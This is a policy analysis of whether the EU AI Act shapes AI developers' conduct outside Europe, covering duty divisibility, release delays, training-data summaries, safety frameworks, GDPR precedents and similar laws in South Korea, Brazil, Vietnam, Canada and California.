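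The Act contains many duties, and a company can decide for each one whether to apply it worldwide or only in Europe. It might secure its model to the EU's standard everywhere but show a legally required notice only in Europe. The decision to stay in the EU market depends on the combined burden of the duties, so a company could leave even if it would accept each duty on its own.

The model assumes that a company in the EU obeys the law. Whether it does depends partly on Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity. Suppose the company in the first case faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it expects a 5% chance of that fine, the expected fine is €30 million, less than the €55 million it would spend on complying. At 10%, the expected fine is €60 million, and complying becomes cheaper. The company would also have to consider damage to its reputation and the Commission's power to order an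 AI model off the market.

### Which duties are hardest to divide

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) stressed that the Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to models, not systems. This matters for divisibility, or how easily a company can offer different versions in different markets, because a developer typically builds many products on one model. The developer can quickly give its French and Canadian apps different menus, but building a second frontier model is a major investment.

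The table ranks the Act's main duties from hardest to easiest to divide.

| Where the company meets the duty | Examples | Cost of two versions (d) | What to expect outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, or in securing the weights | Respecting copyright opt-outs, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, preventing theft | High | The same practice, unless it makes the model much less competitive |
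| In documents | Technical documentation, training summary, incident reports | Low | Public documents reach everyone, while confidential ones may go only to the EU |
| In the user-facing product | Chatbot notices, labels on generated images | Very low | The company's choice, often depending on what customers want |

Security is the clearest example of a duty that a company cannot meet in the EU alone. If the same model weights are on servers in Ireland and Virginia, strong protection in Ireland achieves little, because a thief can steal the copy in Virginia. A developer that takes the duty seriously has to protect every copy, which benefits everyone a stolen model might harm.

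Copyright is more complicated. If a developer removes a newspaper's articles before training, the model lacks them wherever people use it. Training a second model to avoid this is expensive. But c may also be high. If the developer had to remove so much text that its model became worse than its rivals' in America, it would have no cheap way to comply. Such duties can therefore do the most to drive a company out of the EU, even though they can also spread the furthest.

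To prevent dangerous use, a developer can train a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, which affects every user, or run a separate filter over the model's answers. The developer could easily switch off the filter in a country outside the EU, such as Canada, but it would gain very little and take on a good deal of risk. A company may therefore apply a safeguard worldwide, even one that is easy to limit to the EU, if limiting it has no commercial purpose.

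A company pays for testing once, as it does for training, and the results apply wherever it sells the model. But it can release the model in other countries before it finishes the tests for Europe. People in those countries would then use the model for weeks or months before the tests were complete.

For documents, c and d are both close to zero, so the choice depends on smaller considerations. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would share technical documentation outside the EU once they had written it, because some customers would appreciate it and few would object. A company might still withhold it to protect trade secrets or for fear of lawsuits. Companies have no such choice about the training summary, which is public anyway.

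A model report sent to the AI Office is confidential, and a country with no comparable law has no right to a copy. Such a country benefits only if the office reads the report, finds a problem and gets the company to change the model itself. Developers' privacy documents also showed little trace of the Act by November 2025, when *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only those of the French developer Mistral explicitly mentioned it.

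User-facing duties are the easiest to confine to the EU. A company can estimate a user's location from their IP address and show a notice only to people in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung expected such checks to be cheap and thought regulators would probably accept a good-faith effort. They also thought notices could plausibly spread beyond the EU if customers came to see companies that hide their use of chatbots as dishonest.

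This ranking applies only partly to open-weight models, because people everywhere download the same file. That file includes the effects of whatever the developer did in training, but anyone who runs the model can leave out a notice or filter that the developer added to its own app.

### When a company already complies

A duty can change nothing abroad even if a company can't comply with it in the EU alone. Suppose a developer already runs 30 tests for biological risks before each release, and the AI Office would accept 20. The developer complies in every market, but not because of the EU, so K, c and d are all zero in the model. If the office required 35 tests, the EU's effect on people outside it would be the five additional tests.

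Similar conduct in Paris and London is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, since the developer might have acted out of self-interest, in response to California's law, or to reassure its customers. Siegmann and Anderljung noticed this problem in 2022. They thought it plausible that some widely available general models already met many of the draft Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The problem is greatest for the security of model weights. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of euros on a model already has a strong motive to stop competitors from stealing it. It may still protect the weights less than society would want, because a theft could harm many people who are not its customers. The EU rule improves security only if it requires more protection than the company would otherwise choose.

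A rule that doesn't change a company's conduct today can still matter later. If a rival releases models faster by cutting tests, the developer in the example may want to drop from 30 tests to ten. The EU rule would still require 20 for any model it sells in Europe, and because it sells the same model elsewhere, other countries would benefit from those tests too. The rule therefore protects those countries against future cuts, though this would not show in the developer's conduct until it came under pressure to cut tests.

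### Location controls and a shrinking EU share

Crum's objection about divisibility is strongest for products built on AI models. Carmakers and app developers already adapt their software to different countries, and providers can block access to an online AI service from a whole region. Bradford conceded in 2021 that such geo-blocking could make non-divisibility less common.

But geo-blocking only controls who can use a model. A developer that blocks a feature in Europe doesn't have to make that feature comply with EU rules. It cannot, however, train a single model on a newspaper's articles for Americans and leave them out for Europeans. It would have to train a second model or keep the first out of Europe altogether. The objection therefore refutes the expectation that notices and labels must spread, but it is much weaker for training and security.

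Crum also argued, perhaps more damagingly, that customers can often switch AI models without much disruption, whereas leaving a social network means leaving one's contacts behind. If a rule makes a model worse, customers outside the EU can quickly move to a competitor that does not follow it. This raises c in the model, which makes separate versions more attractive even for duties that are expensive to divide. The risk of losing customers is smaller if every leading competitor also sells in the EU and faces the same rule.

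The other long-term threat is that Europe may account for less of the companies' business. Bradford accepted that the EU's share of the world economy will fall, but expected its regulatory power to outlast its economic weight, partly because other powers would take a long time to build comparable institutions.

Based on the four quantities, a falling share seems likely to matter in two ways. First, it could make a company more likely to withdraw from the EU, though that risk looks remote for a company like the one in the first case. Its EU profit could fall from €900 million to just above €55 million, a drop of almost 94%, before it had reason to leave. If a smaller country set its own terms, the company's profit there would start much closer to the point where it had reason to leave.

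Growth outside Europe could have an effect sooner. Some costs of extending a rule rise with the number of customers, such as paying people to review a system's decisions. Siegmann and Anderljung compared this with content moderation at Facebook, which by one 2021 estimate employed between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators. If all of the €15 million cost of extending the rule rose this way, and the company's business outside the EU grew more than fourfold, that cost would exceed the €60 million cost of separate versions. The company would then stop applying the rule worldwide, even if its European profits had not fallen.

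## What companies have done so far

A developer that finds EU rules too costly can skip the EU market or enter it late. Skipped and delayed releases are the easiest company conduct to check because release dates are public.

### Delayed and withheld models

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the largest count of such cases, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

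GovAI examined the causes of 68 cases and tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of them. In nine, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready. The 68 cases seem to count the two markets separately, since 11% of 375 releases is about 41 and 7% is about 26.

The regulation involved was mostly data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models. In 2024, for example, Meta decided not to release in the EU a version of its Llama model that works with images as well as text. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta still planned to release the model in the UK, although British data protection law is very similar.

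GovAI attributes such differences to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If that is right, companies' responses to the AI Act will also be hard to predict from its wording, and will depend heavily on how the AI Office enforces and clarifies it.

Despite the delays, the EU waited only once for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the UK never did. The web app of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, but European developers could build on the model from the first day. Meta had the worst record of the four companies, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK.

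Delays also became rarer. GovAI found no delays among public releases in the first five months of 2026, though companies offered some models only to selected organisations, and Anthropic withdrew others because of American export controls.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. But the duties on general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period studied, and the data end before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

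The attributions also rely on public information. A company that wants lighter regulation has more reason to blame regulation for a delay than to admit that its product was late.

The GovAI study has a bigger limitation as a test of the Brussels effect, because it measured delay relative to the United States. If a developer held a model back in every country until it had finished the tests that the EU requires, GovAI would count no delay, even though this would be a clear example of the de facto effect. Release dates also cannot show whether a model has the same safeguards in the EU and the United States. The study is good evidence that the Act had not driven these four companies out of Europe by May 2026, but it does not establish whether the Act changed anything elsewhere.

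### Citing the Act and following it

The Thomson Reuters Foundation drew on a much broader set of companies to find that 47% of those citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. It used the AI Company Data Initiative, the dataset also used for the Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). The dataset combines what companies have published about their use of AI with their survey answers. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* reports a total of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, one fewer than in the Foundation's later analysis.

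About 35 of the roughly 100 companies outside the EU that cite the Act are American, according to Hajdari, more than from any other country. A little over half of these American companies are in information technology. One in five American IT companies in the dataset cites the Act, the highest rate of any American sector, which makes sense because IT companies are the most likely to sell AI in Europe.

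A company can cite the Act without changing anything. It might list the Act among laws its lawyers are watching, or warn investors that compliance could be expensive. Both count as citations, but neither shows how the company treats its products in Canada, for example. The dataset records what companies say about themselves, and nobody inspected their systems to verify the statements.

The results for specific practices were much weaker. Only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how the review would operate. Thomson Reuters reported from the same dataset that 72% of companies did not assess AI's impact.

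Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data, but worse on staff training (40.6% against 49.4%). The Act may not explain their lead, because large technology companies with big legal departments are more likely both to cite a foreign law and to have a board committee on AI.

Most of the companies in the dataset are also users of AI. The rules that would affect them most, on high-risk uses such as hiring, do not apply until December 2027. Their disclosures may be an early sign of how they will respond, but are weak evidence about frontier developers.

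An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, nevertheless took the Foundation's analysis as a sign that the effect was returning. It conceded that mentions in company policies are not the real test, and noted that some American companies had responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

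Signing the Code of Practice commits a company to much more than a citation does, because the Code contains specific steps and the AI Office can ask about them. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The Commission gave no reason for the lower number.

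Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU AI Code of Practice, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of the code, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. The best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are also absent from the list of signatories.

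Companies that signed the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Both points suggest that signing was a decision about how to deal with EU regulators and may not reflect any plan for customers elsewhere.

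The European Commission accepted that signatories might need time to put some measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity. The list of signatories shows only which companies promised to comply in Europe, so evidence of an effect beyond Europe has to come from what those companies later published and did.

### Training summaries

The Act requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, so an author in Leeds or a newspaper in Toronto can read them too. These summaries are the best available test of whether the Act by itself changes what frontier developers do, because developers had been disclosing less and less about training data before the requirement began.

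For most of the first year, large developers did very little. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European digital policy group Open Future, looked at new models from three companies that had signed the Code, including Google. The companies had published a few paragraphs, although the AI Office's template calls for several pages of answers. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that the companies were exploiting the one-year delay before enforcement.

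In mid-2026, shortly before enforcement began, Maynard was compiling a personal dataset of the summaries and had found completed templates for 11 models from seven providers. The providers included Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as Meta, which had refused to sign the Code. Anthropic and Mistral, which had both signed in full, were not among them.

On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin published a new count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL found 39 summaries, including some from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Part of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, since AIAL found several summaries only by chance. But a better search alone probably does not explain how Anthropic and Mistral went from no completed template to separate summaries for individual models.

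California has had a law on training data since January 2026, so some developers would have published something anyway. But that law has no equivalent of the EU template, and it had already applied for seven months before the rise in August. The timing of the rise fits the start of EU enforcement much better.

AIAL graded 38 public summaries of training content, mostly giving them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), an earlier paper by AIAL's researchers, sets out a way to grade such documents. The grades reflect AIAL's own reading of the Act, which may be stricter than the AI Office's.

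The template asks which websites a company collected data from, but AIAL found no provider that named them. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Newspapers inside and outside the EU therefore cannot work out whether their articles were in the training data.

Google covered whole families of models with a single document. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It might justify the omission if Sol were only a modified version of Luna. AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others had recently released models.

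Other documents are harder to get from outside the EU. OpenAI tells customers to request model documentation through a form, which its AI Act guidance lists under EU customer support. OpenAI may also answer requests from companies that sell only in Britain, but it does not promise to.

### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks matter more than training summaries for people outside the EU, because they determine which tests a developer runs and when it holds a model back. Most large Western developers now publish one. In *Indicator Risk Governance* (late 2025), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

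| Developer | First safety framework | Code of Practice | Public training summary, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Signed in full | Yes, for individual models |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Signed in full | For some recent models |
| Google | May 2024 | Signed in full | Yes, sometimes one for a whole family |
| Meta | February 2025 | Refused | Yes, for at least one model |
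| xAI | 2025 | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| DeepSeek | None listed | Not signed | None found |
| Alibaba | None listed | Not signed | None found |

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet both California's law on frontier developers and the Code of Practice. For the Code, the document is a public summary of a longer framework. The AI Office in Brussels is entitled to the full version, so its officials can learn more than officials in London who have only the public document.

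OpenAI's framework describes one process for assessing a model, with no separate European version. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. That promise has no geographical limit, so a British customer should benefit from it as much as a French one.

Other parts of OpenAI's framework do depend on location. For models subject to the EU Act, OpenAI promises to update its risk report if it has reason to think the original grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and an American company in the group for complying with California's law. The framework names nobody with a similar responsibility for Britain, Canada or Japan.

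If an update for the AI Office revealed a serious problem, OpenAI would probably fix the model for everybody, since it sells much the same model in all these places.

Anthropic also keeps two documents. In December 2025, it published a compliance framework for California's law "and other regulatory requirements", and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with its Preparedness Framework. A company can change its voluntary document whenever it likes, but its compliance document is harder to weaken. This matters to other countries because EU law does not back a safeguard that appears only in the voluntary policy.

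Labels on AI-generated content are a partial exception to the expectation that companies would meet user-facing duties only in Europe. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI said it was extending its hidden watermarks from images to audio and working on text, in line with a separate EU code on AI-generated content. It described these as measures for its systems in general. Watermarks may be harder to limit to one region than on-screen notices, because images made elsewhere can quickly spread to Europe.

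### The data protection record

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so researchers have had much longer to study its effects abroad than those of the AI Act. Companies responded in opposite ways from the start. Microsoft extended the law's main rights, such as the right to see and delete one's data, to its consumers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which weakened their claim to protection under EU law.

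Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, provided some of the best evidence that the GDPR had an effect abroad. They followed more than 110,000 websites for 12 months before the law took effect and six months after. Many websites request material from other companies, for example to count visitors or choose advertisements. The researchers counted these requests, each of which can pass on data about the visitor.

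Websites cut them substantially after the GDPR took effect, including websites that the law did not bind. This is close to what the theory predicts. The study measured what websites did, which is more convincing evidence than what they promised.

One side effect was that Google, the largest supplier of these web technologies, lost less business than its competitors, so its share of important markets rose. A website that wants to reduce its legal risk may keep the one supplier it trusts to comply and drop the rest. Small AI developers could lose customers in the same way if buyers treat EU compliance as a sign of quality and only the largest companies can afford it.

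Six months is a short time, however. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied which outside suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites loaded for visitors from the EU. Websites used 15% fewer suppliers a week after the GDPR took effect, but the overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018. It lasted only for advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. If companies relax even in Europe once they think nobody is checking, they probably won't do better for customers elsewhere.

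Research on privacy policies gives less support for a strong Brussels effect. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) examined the privacy policies of American online services and found little sign that the GDPR had led them to offer Americans the same terms as Europeans. ("California effect" is an older name for the same idea, after that state's strict rules on car emissions.) Many services with customers on both continents wrote separate provisions for Europeans and left Americans with weaker rights.

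*Filling the Void* (Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, 2024) also studied privacy policies for American consumers but reached a more positive result, finding that EU privacy law had spilled over into them. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and companies could use European terms where American law offered none.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A website that removes a tracker from its code removes it for everyone unless the company builds a second version, while a lawyer can easily add a paragraph to a privacy policy that applies only to EU users. On this evidence, the AI Act should have more effect outside the EU on how companies train and secure models than on the rights they offer their users.

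Privacy policies are also an imperfect measure. A company might delete an American's data on request without promising to, and Frankenreiter's method would miss that effect. It might also promise more than it does. California has had its own privacy law since January 2020, so researchers cannot attribute every later improvement for Americans to the EU.

### Separating the Act from other causes

The same problem is worse for frontier AI, because developers were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its first version to 19 September 2023, almost two years before the Code of Practice. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google's AI laboratory became the third frontier company to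 adopt such a framework, in May 2024. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies that had one, including some that had promised to at a summit in Seoul.

Influence also ran from companies to the EU. On signing the Code in July 2025, Anthropic said that the Code's safety requirements "build upon" Anthropic's own policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the relationship a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". If the Code's drafters copied good practice from Anthropic, the resemblance between the Code and Anthropic's conduct is not evidence that the Code changed that conduct.

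The dates also do not prove that the companies acted independently of the Act. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, the same month that OpenAI published its first framework. A company that expects a law can start to comply early, to spread the cost or to influence the final text. This explanation fits the policies that followed in 2024 and 2025 better than Anthropic's first policy, which came before the agreement.

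Changes that only the EU asked for are more informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the four risks that the Code requires signatories to always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The first three were already common in company frameworks, and California's law covers them too, but harmful manipulation was much less common.

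Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. The company attributed the update to work with outside experts and lessons from earlier versions. The timing suggests that the Code may have contributed, but does not prove it.

OpenAI offers stronger evidence of the EU's influence. Its Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as a risk, but the company dropped that category in April 2025. The framework OpenAI wrote in 2026 to comply with the Code then included harmful manipulation, a change that would be hard to explain without the EU. The same document also closely follows California's law in defining severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

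The Code seems to have put manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks, but it is less clear that the company now releases any model differently. OpenAI's framework sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where the company calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it.

EU rules may also be stopping developers from weakening their frameworks, an effect that would not yet show in what they do. Anthropic made this argument for California's law, saying that it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later".

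To isolate the Act's effect, a researcher would need to measure conduct outside the EU, before and after the rules began, and compare it with something similar that the rules did not affect. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here A is the practice that the EU rule affects, B is the comparison, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. As an invented example, suppose that developers spent 20 days testing each model for manipulation before the Code and 32 days after it, and that they also sell these models in Britain. Over the same period, testing for biological risks, which their own policies already required, rose from 40 days to 48. Manipulation testing grew by 12 days and biological testing by eight, so the estimated effect of the Code is four days.

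The answer is reliable only if both kinds of testing would have grown equally without the Code. If models had suddenly improved at biology, making biological risks more urgent, the comparison would understate the Code's effect.

A natural way to study the Act's effect would be to compare companies it covers with companies it doesn't. Peukert and colleagues could do this for the GDPR because thousands of websites were outside the law's reach. Frontier AI has no such group, because every leading American developer sells in the EU and the main Chinese ones publish weights that Europeans can download. A researcher could instead compare models just above and just below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but few models are that close to it, and a developer might deliberately keep a model below it.

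The timing of a company's change can help show which rule prompted it, but only if nothing else happened at the same time. The Act's duties began in August 2025, California's law followed in January 2026, and EU enforcement started in August 2026. On 30 September 2026, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed with President Trump on independent audits and stronger internal controls. The agreement came only about eight weeks after EU enforcement started, and the new training summaries appeared at the start of that period. If one of these companies hires an outside auditor in 2027, the US agreement and the EU Act will both be plausible explanations.

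A simpler study could at least establish whether companies treat countries alike. Researchers could open accounts in Paris, London and São Paulo, put the same requests to the same model on the same day, and record what it refuses and which notices it shows. Repeating this before and after each change in EU rules could show whether companies introduced a safeguard everywhere at once, later outside Europe, or only in Europe.

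## How EU rules enter other countries' laws

A company that voluntarily applies an EU rule in Canada can stop at any time. If Canada's parliament copied the rule into law, the company would have to follow it there even after leaving the European market. Many legislatures copied EU data protection law, and the EU hoped they would do the same with the AI Act. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, approved the Act in 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard".

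Since then, South Korea and Vietnam have brought laws with European features into force, Brazil's bill has stalled, and Canada's has lapsed. Several American states have passed laws on frontier developers that resemble the EU's Code of Practice, though much of the resemblance has causes other than EU influence.

### Why a legislature might copy the Act

Writing a law on AI takes technical knowledge that many governments lack, and the Act is a ready-made text with definitions, risk categories and lists of high-risk uses. Almada and Radu suggested that some countries might in effect leave the complicated parts of regulation to the EU.

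Some parts of the Act are much easier to copy than others. A legislature can copy the ban on social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour, in a sentence or two. But most of the Act, as Crum observed, sets up procedures and leaves the substance to be decided later. European standards bodies write the technical rules for high-risk systems, and the AI Office organises the codes for general-purpose models. A country that copied only the articles would have to create similar bodies or wait for the EU's to finish. Tanium's *What You Need to Know About South Korea’s New AI Law* quotes Kwang Bae Park of the Korean law firm Lee & Ko, who thought the Act's detail and breadth made it hard for individual countries to adopt.

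Companies can also lobby their home governments to copy the Act. A company that has already paid to comply loses little if its home country adopts the same rules, and competitors that sell only at home would have to pay the same cost. But a company that complies in Europe may still prefer lighter rules elsewhere. Amazon signed the whole Code of Practice, yet its cloud business, AWS, has presented South Korea's law as a reference for other countries, according to Shim (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. The Korean government has focused on guidance rather than penalties in the law's first year.

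Trade gave countries a strong reason to copy the GDPR. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, so a Japanese company benefits if Japan's own law qualifies. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, which is probably the main reason to expect less copying than with the GDPR. A Korean company that sells a hiring tool in Germany has to meet EU rules whatever Korean law requires. The EU can agree to recognise other countries' product tests, and *Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, lists mutual recognition among the subjects of the EU's digital partnerships with countries such as Canada and South Korea. Such recognition could save exporters money, but a partner would not need to copy the whole Act to get it.

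Shared technical standards can make countries' laws more alike even when no country copies another's statute. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. South Korea asks companies to make an effort to assess how high-impact AI affects people's rights, and Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that companies may reuse documents they wrote for ISO/IEC 42001 or for the EU's own rights assessment. European and international standards bodies also coordinate and influence each other, so a requirement that South Korea adopts from the EU may have originated in an international committee.

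### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

Much of South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's rules. Companies that use "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending must manage its risks and make sure people supervise it. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label deepfakes. Large foreign companies without a Korean office need a domestic representative. Developers of the most powerful models must manage risks throughout a model's life and report safety incidents to the science ministry within 24 hours.

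One threshold in the Korean guidelines may come directly from the European Commission. A company that retrains at least a third of the parameters in another developer's model can take on that developer's safety duties. The Commission also suggested a threshold of one third, though it measures computing power.

South Korea's duties for the most powerful models begin at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. This threshold seems to come from the United States, where President Biden used the same number in a 2023 executive order on AI. To fall under the Korean duties, a model must also be state of the art and able to affect people's lives, safety or rights on a wide scale.

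South Korea's AI law leaves out the Act's bans, as the lawyer Sönke Lund pointed out in the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*. It also divides duties more evenly between developers and the companies that build services on their models, whereas the EU puts most of them on the provider. Much of the law has purposes other than restricting AI, and ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) describes it as the first national law to combine AI strategy, support for industry and regulation.

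South Korea's law differs most from the EU's in enforcement. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The EU can fine a large provider hundreds of millions of euros. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, reports that the ministry will generally impose no fines for at least the first year unless someone dies or suffers a serious violation of their rights.

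IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the law "largely an empty shell" and predicts that the real oversight will come from privacy law. This is slightly overstated, since the ministry can already order a company to correct a violation. But the fine for ignoring such an order would be negligible for a frontier developer.

Lee and Nam (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화* that Korean businesses expected little extra effect at home when EU enforcement began in August 2026, because Korea's own AI law, the Basic Act, already applied. Exporters still had to prepare for EU enforcement. In November the Korean government decided to rely on the Basic Act and other existing laws where possible and to write new ones only for gaps such as defence, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026).

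### Brazil

Brazil's Bill 2338 follows the EU more closely. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil’s Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) described it as "modeled on the EU AI Act". The bill bans systems that pose an "excessive risk" and sets stricter rules for high-risk ones, such as AI for medical diagnosis or border control.

Brazil's AI bill goes further than the EU AI Act in some respects. According to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*, the Senate's text bans autonomous weapons, whereas the EU Act excludes military AI. The bill also covers civil liability, which the EU planned to address in a separate directive that it later shelved.

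Brazil's Senate weakened the AI bill before passing it. In November 2024 the senator in charge of the bill removed protections for workers, including those on mass layoffs, after requests from the National Confederation of Industries. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, by Data Privacy Brasil, a group that opposed the changes, describes how the text moved towards business interests that autumn. The senators also kept social media algorithms off the high-risk list. Lobbying made the bill less like the EU's law, perhaps because Brazilian manufacturers that sell mostly at home had no EU compliance costs that they would want their rivals to bear too.

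The Senate approved the bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, and it has been in the Chamber of Deputies since then. The Chamber's president planned a vote for 27 May 2026, but it did not take place. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reported that, as of 21 August, the vote still had no date. Meanwhile, the data protection authority and the sector regulators have been developing their own rules.

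A vote in the Chamber might not settle the matter. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* explains that only the executive can propose new administrative bodies, so the government had to submit a second bill in December 2025 to create the supervisory system. The deputies have to combine the two bills, and if they change the Senate's text significantly, it goes back to the Senate.

### Vietnam and Canada

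Vietnam moved much faster, with its National Assembly passing a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, requires providers to check high-risk systems before use, and makes companies disclose when people are dealing with AI. The medium tier covers systems that might mislead people who don't realise they are using AI, a concern similar to the one behind the EU's transparency rules.

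An earlier draft also had a top tier for "unacceptable" risk, as the EU AI Act does. The final law replaced that tier with a list of prohibited acts. Like South Korea's law, it supports the domestic industry, with a national fund for AI development. Companies whose systems were already in use generally have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have six more months.

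Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The original text regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define that term later. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose systems, partly to bring the bill closer to the EU AI Act. Critics still objected that the government had consulted too few people and had put the new regulator inside the ministry that promotes the industry.

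The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI that May, soon said that the country should put less emphasis on regulation. Canada was left with a voluntary code for generative AI from September 2023, which resembles the British approach more than the European one.

### Three American state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have each approved one.

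California's law, SB 53, grew out of SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have put duties on the companies that rented them computing power. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found that bill too burdensome.

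SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is much lighter. A large developer has to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. It may decide whether to hire outside evaluators, but must disclose whether it did. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about models that a developer uses only internally. Under SB 53, a large developer must also manage catastrophic risks from these models and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. The EU Act may not apply to such models until the developer puts them on the market.

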